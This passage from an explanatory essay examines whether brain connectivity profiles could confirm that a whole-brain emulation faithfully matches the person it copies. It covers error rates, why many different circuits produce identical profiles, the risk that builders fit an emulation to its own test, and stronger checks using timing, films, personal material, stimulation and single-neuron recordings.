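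Better evidence will be hard to collect because researchers can't change people's values on purpose and seldom know in advance whose values will change. One option is to follow people with an early form of frontotemporal dementia, which often alters personality and social behavior before it affects memory. Their profiles would probably change, but the cause might be the loss of brain tissue rather than the change in character. Healthy people who undergo a religious or political conversion would provide a cleaner test. To include enough of them, researchers would have to scan thousands of people repeatedly over several years and give them the same values questionnaire each time. They would also need to include people whose values stayed the same, to measure how much profiles drift without a change in values.

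### How often the check would mislead

The check can raise a false alarm by flagging a faithful emulation, or give false comfort by passing one that has changed in a way the person would have cared about. How common these errors are depends on how many emulations have changed, how many of those the check catches, and how many faithful ones it flags. The table uses an assumed rate of one changed emulation in ten. The rates in its first two columns are invented, except the 11%, which is the chance of catching the subtle alteration in the earlier worked example.

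| Changed emulations caught | Faithful emulations flagged | Mismatches that are false alarms | Matches that are false comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 36% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 69% | 3% |
| 11% | 5% | 80% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the change has no effect on the profile, so the check flags changed and faithful emulations equally often. An emulation that passes still has the original 10% chance of being changed.

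The evidence suggests that researchers would flag more than the 5% of faithful emulations they aim for. The sleep classifier flagged 15% of rested people in the study that Wen and colleagues used to train it, but 19% and 32% in two other groups, whose scans differed in length and in what people did in the scanner. An emulation's simulated scan would probably differ from the baseline in more ways, and it might also come from a brain with slightly wrong alertness and no limbs to move. Unless researchers correct for these effects, most mismatches could easily be false alarms, as in the second row.

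Researchers can reduce false alarms by scanning the person when tired, rested, medicated and out of practice at a skill, to learn how each state changes that person's profile. If an emulation's mismatch resembles the change seen after a sleepless night, they can adjust the emulation's alertness and repeat the check. The resemblance wouldn't prove that the cause was harmless, but a mismatch that disappeared after the adjustment would be much less worrying.

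The evidence on whether a matching profile could hide a real change in the person covers only the extremes. The check would almost certainly catch a disturbance as large as psilocybin's and would probably miss a change in mood. Nobody has measured how a lasting change in values affects a profile, so its effect could fall anywhere between those two.

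## Different brains with the same profile, and tests that could separate them

A matching profile can't rule out a difference inside the brain, because many different brains would produce the same profile. With the 268-region atlas that Finn's group used, a profile has 35,778 numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of synapses in a human brain at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. Even at the lower figure, there are 2.8 billion synapses for each number in the profile.

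A profile with its correlations rounded to two decimal places would fit into about 34 kilobytes. Storing one yes-or-no answer for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, over 300 million times as much. A finer atlas barely narrows this gap, since 1,000 regions still leave 200 million synapses for each connection in the profile.

Each region's signal is also an average over many neurons. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so dividing it into 268 regions would put about 60 million in each, and the average doesn't show which of them fired.

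Counting doesn't show that the hidden differences matter. People could probably gain or lose many synapses without anyone noticing. Living brains also grow by similar rules, so they are a small sample of all the brains that could share a profile, and perhaps two living brains rarely share one. That is less reassuring for an emulation, because a construction error can produce a brain that would never have grown naturally.

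### Two systems with one profile

A stronger argument comes from a model so simple that we can work out exactly what the profile leaves open. It treats each region as a single quantity and assumes that regions affect each other in proportion to their activity:

dx = Ax dt + noise

Here x lists each region's activity, and A is a table of influences. *Spectral Dynamic Causal Modelling* (2023) explains that the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which activity in region *j* changes activity in region *i*. The diagonal entries are normally negative because a region's activity dies away unless something renews it.

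The noise stands for everything else that disturbs the regions, and Q is the table of its covariances. (A covariance is a correlation before anyone divides by the size of the fluctuations.) The activity has its own table of covariances, Σ, which in this section is a table and not a sum. Dividing its entries by the size of each region's fluctuations gives the connectivity profile. Once the activity has settled into a steady pattern, the tables satisfy:

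AΣ + ΣAᵀ = −Q

The superscript T means we flip the table across its diagonal. The left side is the rate at which the regions' influences change the covariances. In a steady state, it cancels Q, the rate at which noise adds to the covariances.

Casti, Baggio and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Brain Networks with Prescribed Functional Connectivity*, prove how much freedom this equation leaves. Its left side is the table AΣ plus the same table flipped. Any table is the sum of a symmetric part, which flipping leaves alone, and an antisymmetric part, S, in which flipping reverses every sign. Adding the flipped table doubles the symmetric part and cancels S. The equation therefore fixes the symmetric part at −Q/2 and puts no limit on S:

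AΣ = −Q/2 + S

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives the influences:

A = (−Q/2 + S)Σ⁻¹

Each choice of S gives a different set of influences, but they all produce the same Σ. Casti and colleagues also prove that all of these systems are stable, so we can't rule any out by arguing that its activity would grow without limit.

Suppose two regions have a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.5, and receive independent noise with Q = 2I (2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere). If S is zero, then:

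A = [[−1.33, 0.67], [0.67, −1.33]]

The first pair of numbers gives the influences on region 1, and the second pair the influences on region 2. Each region pushes the other at a rate of 0.67. If the off-diagonal entries of S are 0.5 and −0.5 instead, then:

A = [[−1.67, 1.33], [0, −1]]

Now region 2 drives region 1, and region 1 has no effect on region 2. Swapping the two signs in S would reverse the direction of influence. All of these systems have a correlation of exactly 0.5, so their profiles are identical however long anyone records them.

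With 268 regions, A has 71,824 entries. The covariances fix 36,046 quantities, leaving the 35,778 free entries of S undetermined. Even in this simple model, with perfect measurements and known noise, the activity correlations determine only about half of the quantities needed to specify how the regions influence one another.

### From the proof to real brains

The proof concerns the activity itself, whereas a scanner records slow changes in blood oxygen. Slowing the signal down could in principle separate two systems whose raw activity has the same correlations, but it hardly does in the two-region example. If the rates are per second, the correlation for fluctuations that repeat every 10 seconds is 0.68 in the two-way system and 0.70 in the one-way system. For fluctuations that repeat every 100 seconds, it is 0.80 in both. With more regions, the slow correlations could differ more. But a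 table of slow correlations still has only about half as many numbers as A, so other sets of influences would produce the same table.

The free part also seems to be large in real brains. Casti and colleagues calculated S for 20 mice from an earlier fMRI study's estimates of the influences, and found that it was substantially larger than in random stable systems scaled to be comparable. The estimates come from fitting a linear model to the scans, so this isn't a direct measurement of S, but the results give no reason to assume that S is close to zero.

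Real neurons don't respond in proportion to their input, so the formula for A doesn't apply to a brain. The problem it illustrates probably does, because a nonlinear model usually has more adjustable quantities than a linear one, while the profile stays the same length.

If an emulation is built from a good synapse map, the map would rule out many choices of S that the formula allows, because it shows which neurons connect and in which direction. If no fibers ran from region 1 to region 2, for instance, only the one-way system would remain. But this information comes from the map, and the profile adds nothing to it. The map may leave out how strongly each synapse acts and how neuromodulators alter it, and those are the settings most likely to be wrong in an emulation with correct wiring.

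### Lobsters and crabs

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, found the same problem in a nonlinear model of a real circuit. In this circuit, from the lobster's stomach, groups of neurons fire in a fixed order to produce the pyloric rhythm. The researchers reduced it to three model neurons and seven synapses, gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six versions, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

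About 20% of the combinations fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the timing, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. They found 452,516 model circuits, or 2.2%, that were within the normal range on all 15. In one pair with very similar rhythms, every conductance that they compared differed by at least a factor of three. (A conductance measures how easily current flows through a synapse or a cell's membrane.)

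Even when the researchers used a stricter standard, keeping only circuits within 10% of one medium-speed rhythm on every feature, 633 remained, and most of the synapses still covered nearly the whole range of strengths. One synapse was weak in almost every successful circuit, as it is in real lobsters. So matching the output constrains some of a circuit's internal properties, but it can leave most of them undetermined.

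*Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether a database of models can adequately show how much real circuits vary. That is a fair objection to a claim about lobsters, but it matters less for emulations, because an emulation is itself a model and the database shows directly that a model can produce the right output with the wrong settings.

In living crustaceans, too, the activity of ion channel genes varies two- to sixfold between individuals within a single type of neuron, although their pyloric rhythms are almost indistinguishable, according to *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit*.

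Larger models have the same difficulty. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million rat cortical neurons with 14.2 billion synapses between them, and the simulation's spontaneous activity was comparable to that of a living rat. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that different settings could have produced similar activity, so the match doesn't confirm that the model has the right biology or that it would predict anything new.

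### Fitting the emulation to its test

A match is weaker evidence if the builders adjusted the emulation until it matched. They could do so innocently, because preserved tissue may not reveal every property of every cell, and modelers usually choose missing values so that the model reproduces recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two uses for recordings: setting a model's parameters and checking the finished model. If builders use the same recordings for both, the check mostly confirms that the fitting worked.

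In the two-region example, builders who know that the correlation should be 0.5 can produce it by having either region influence the other. A whole-brain emulation would take more effort to adjust, but it has far more settings to adjust.

Fitting could also distort estimates of traits. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023) reports that small alterations to connectivity data drastically changed how well models performed, even though the altered data correlated at 0.99 with the original. Random errors would rarely have such an effect. But if builders adjusted an emulation until a trait model produced the expected result, they might achieve this through very slight changes to the profile, without restoring the trait.

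Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, had an AI system build models of a simulated zebrafish larva whose circuitry they knew completely. The simulated larva has 36 groups of neurons that respond to moving stripes and control swimming. A language model wrote hundreds of candidate programs to predict the activity of these groups, and a search procedure kept improving the programs that predicted best.

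The fish saw four patterns of motion. The search used recordings from three of them, except for the last fifth of each recording. On these held-back parts, the best program's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods. Its predictions were much worse on the fourth pattern, which the search never used. The program's internal connections were also wrong. In the simulated fish, one group of visual areas gets its input from another, but in the program the receiving areas mostly influenced each other.

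The researchers then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that showed which connections existed but not how strong they were. The best program now recovered the direction and relative strength of the influences, with less than a thirtieth of the earlier error, and performed much better on the new pattern. This is encouraging for emulations, which would start from a wiring diagram. But the search also used complete, noise-free recordings of every group of neurons, which nobody can get from a human brain.

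### What withheld sessions can restore

One remedy is to withhold some baseline sessions from the builders and test the emulation only against those. This exposes an emulation that fits the noise in particular recordings. If the builders exactly copied the profile from one nine-minute scan, the emulation's profile would correlate at 1.00 with that scan but, by the MyConnectome estimate, at only about 0.67 with a withheld one.

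However, a flawless emulation would score no higher with nine minutes of recording. Builders who copied the average of 90 minutes of scans could expect to score 0.80, more than the person's own repeat scan. In either case, a program that only replayed a stored profile would pass.

Withholding sessions can't prevent this, because the withheld sessions contain the same lasting profile as the ones the builders saw. Orlichenko and colleagues had the same problem when scans of one person appeared in both their training and their test data. The zebrafish results also support this, since the faulty program did extremely well on withheld recordings of familiar patterns.

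Withholding whole kinds of session from the builders is therefore a better test. In the Midnight Scan Club data, two profiles of one person correlated at about 0.87 when they came from the same task and 0.79 when they came from different tasks. If the builders had seen only resting scans and copied the resting profile, their emulation would score about 0.79 on a withheld task, while a faithful emulation doing that task could reach 0.87. The difference is large enough to detect with good recordings.

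Even this doesn't fully protect against builders who never use the baseline. Some models generate functional connectivity from a map of the brain's wiring. *Characterization of regional differences in resting-state fMRI with a data-driven network model* describes one whose simulated connectivity resembled the measured connectivity less when the researchers added large errors to the map. An emulation's match could likewise come partly from anatomy, so the control runs described earlier are still necessary.

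Withheld sessions also lose value with repeated use. In the earlier example, an emulation fails if it scores below 0.72, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. An altered emulation with a true mean of 0.65 would pass 4% of the time, but if its builders could make 20 independent attempts and report the best, it would pass 56% of the time. To prevent this, an independent group should keep the sessions, and the builders should commit to one version of the emulation and a fixed number of runs before anyone computes a score.

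### Timing

The stronger tests below differ in how much extra recording they need from the person. Comparing activity at different moments needs none, because the baseline recording already contains the information. An ordinary profile ignores the order of the images, so shuffling them would leave every correlation unchanged. A *time-lagged correlation* compares activity in one region with activity in another a moment later, so it depends on the order.

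The table shows the results of this test and a second one, stimulation, for the two systems from the proof. A "push" is a brief input that raises one region's activity by 1.

| Measurement | Two-way system | One-way system |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation at the same moment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Region 1 with region 2 one second earlier | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Region 2 with region 1 one second earlier | 0.35 | 0.18 |
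| Response in region 2, one second after a push to region 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Response in region 1, one second after a push to region 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

In the one-way system, region 2 predicts what region 1 will do better than region 1 predicts what region 2 will do. The lagged values can even recover the influences. If C is the table of lagged covariances for a delay of τ, then:

e^(Aτ) = CΣ⁻¹

Here e^(Aτ) is the table of responses at a time τ after a push. For the one-way system with a delay of one second, the calculation gives exactly 0 for the effect of region 1 on region 2. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) uses the same product of lagged covariances and inverse covariances to estimate a network's connections from recordings that each cover only some of its neurons. *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping between effective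 connectivity and correlations* (2014) shows that in certain models of spiking neurons, too, correlations that include timing determine the influences between populations, with some exceptions.

The drawback is that blood vessels have their own delays. Suppose the vessels in region 1 of the two-way system respond one second later than those in region 2. The lagged correlations would then be about 0.50 and 0.19, very similar to those of the one-way system, although the correlation at the same moment would also fall from 0.50 to 0.35. MEG avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on blood flow. It may also help because Casti and colleagues found that a larger S moves activity from slow fluctuations to faster ones.

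Lagged correlations are also misleading when something outside the measured regions drives two of those regions with different delays. They describe only averages over whole regions, so they can't reveal a fault that leaves those averages unchanged.

### Films and personal material

When a person is at rest, nobody knows what caused a given rise or fall in brain activity, so researchers can compare only overall statistics. During a film, they know what the person saw and heard at each moment, so they can check whether a region in the emulation responds to the same scenes as the corresponding region in the person. That match is much harder to produce by adjusting a table of correlations.

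In the zebrafish experiment, Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input to predict the fish's activity. It did worse than a crude forecast based only on the average of past activity. With the input restored, its error was practically zero. A perfect emulation tested without the right input could therefore score worse than a very poor model.

Many scenes produce similar responses in other people, so a match with the person means little until researchers subtract the average response of other viewers. The emulation will remember the film, so the person should watch it twice during the baseline, some months apart. Researchers could then compare the emulation's viewing, which would be the third, with the person's second.

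Tests that use personal material would come closer to testing character. Linssen and Koene propose behavioral tests that include recalling particular memories, and researchers could scan the person during a similar test. They might show photographs of the person's family mixed with photographs of strangers, or play statements that the person finds admirable or offensive. A faithful emulation should show the same differences in activity as the person did between family and strangers, or between admirable and offensive statements. Researchers could compare both with scans of other people given the same material.

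Nobody has tried this on an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues note that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single fMRI image, so fMRI would blur the response to one phrase in a sentence. As with behavioral tests, the material also covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. But unlike an interview, it could detect an emulation that gives the person's old answer to a question while its brain responds differently.

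### Stimulation

The most direct way to find out which parts of a system influence which others is to disturb one part and watch the rest. In the table, a push to region 1 affects region 2 in the two-way system but not in the one-way system. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want data from targeted disturbances, or perturbations, as well as passive recordings. In animals, researchers can switch chosen neurons on or off with optogenetics, a technique that makes the cells sensitive to light.

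This isn't currently feasible in people. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse from outside the head, affects large groups of neurons at once. So does deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery. Magnetic stimulation is probably the better choice for a baseline, and EEG could record how the response spreads. Builders would then have to calculate the currents that the same pulse would cause in the emulated tissue, and an error in that calculation could be mistaken for an error in the emulation.

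Experiments on crabs provide evidence that disturbing a neural circuit reveals differences between animals that its ordinary activity hides. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* reports that warming or cooling the pyloric circuits of two species disrupted their rhythm at different temperatures in different individuals. Heat also disrupted the rhythm in many different ways, whereas cold usually slowed it until particular neurons stopped taking part. Heat therefore separated the animals better than cold did, so the choice of disturbance matters.

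Nobody would push a person's brain to failure to get a baseline, but milder disturbances are part of ordinary life. The scans of the person when tired or medicated, suggested in an earlier section to reduce false alarms, could also serve as perturbation tests. If a sleepless night shifted the person's profile, a faithful emulation's profile should shift in the same way when its builders simulate a sleepless night. There would be no reason to expect that shift from an emulation that only reproduced the rested profile.

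*Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* points out that random stimulation makes connections easier to estimate but disrupts the natural activity that researchers want to study. Even when stimulation is safe, a baseline therefore needs recordings both with and without it, in separate sessions.

Perturbation data from other brains would also help. If builders knew the general rules for how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behavior, they could set an emulation's parameters from the tissue alone and keep all the person's recordings for the check. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) reports that no standardized dataset yet combines detailed structure, molecular labels and activity under controlled perturbation, so nobody can learn those rules reliably. Until such a dataset exists, builders will be tempted to fit the emulation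 to the person's recordings.

### Single neurons

Recording individual neurons would test the emulation at the level where it is meant to be accurate. Using electrodes in human volunteers, researchers have found neurons that respond to particular speech sounds and others that respond to the meanings of words. If researchers could locate the electrode's path in the preserved tissue, they might be able to match some recorded cells to their emulated counterparts and compare how the two respond to the same sentence.

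The obstacle is coverage, because surgical recordings have captured only about 100 neurons at a time, out of 86 billion. A small sample can still be informative if faults are spread evenly. If 5% of the emulated neurons behaved wrongly, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time. But an electrode samples a single spot, and a fault in the brain's dopamine system, for example, might hardly affect the neurons near the electrode. Few people would accept brain surgery just to improve a baseline, so these recordings will mostly come from patients who need electrodes for medical reasons.

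For most people, the practical additions are timing, films, personal material and perhaps magnetic stimulation. Researchers can't know in advance which of these will expose a given fault, so they should withhold a varied set of recordings for testing. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing an emulation with versions that have different settings. If several versions matched the resting baseline equally well, researchers could look for the film or stimulus that made their responses differ most, then compare those responses with the person's withheld recording.
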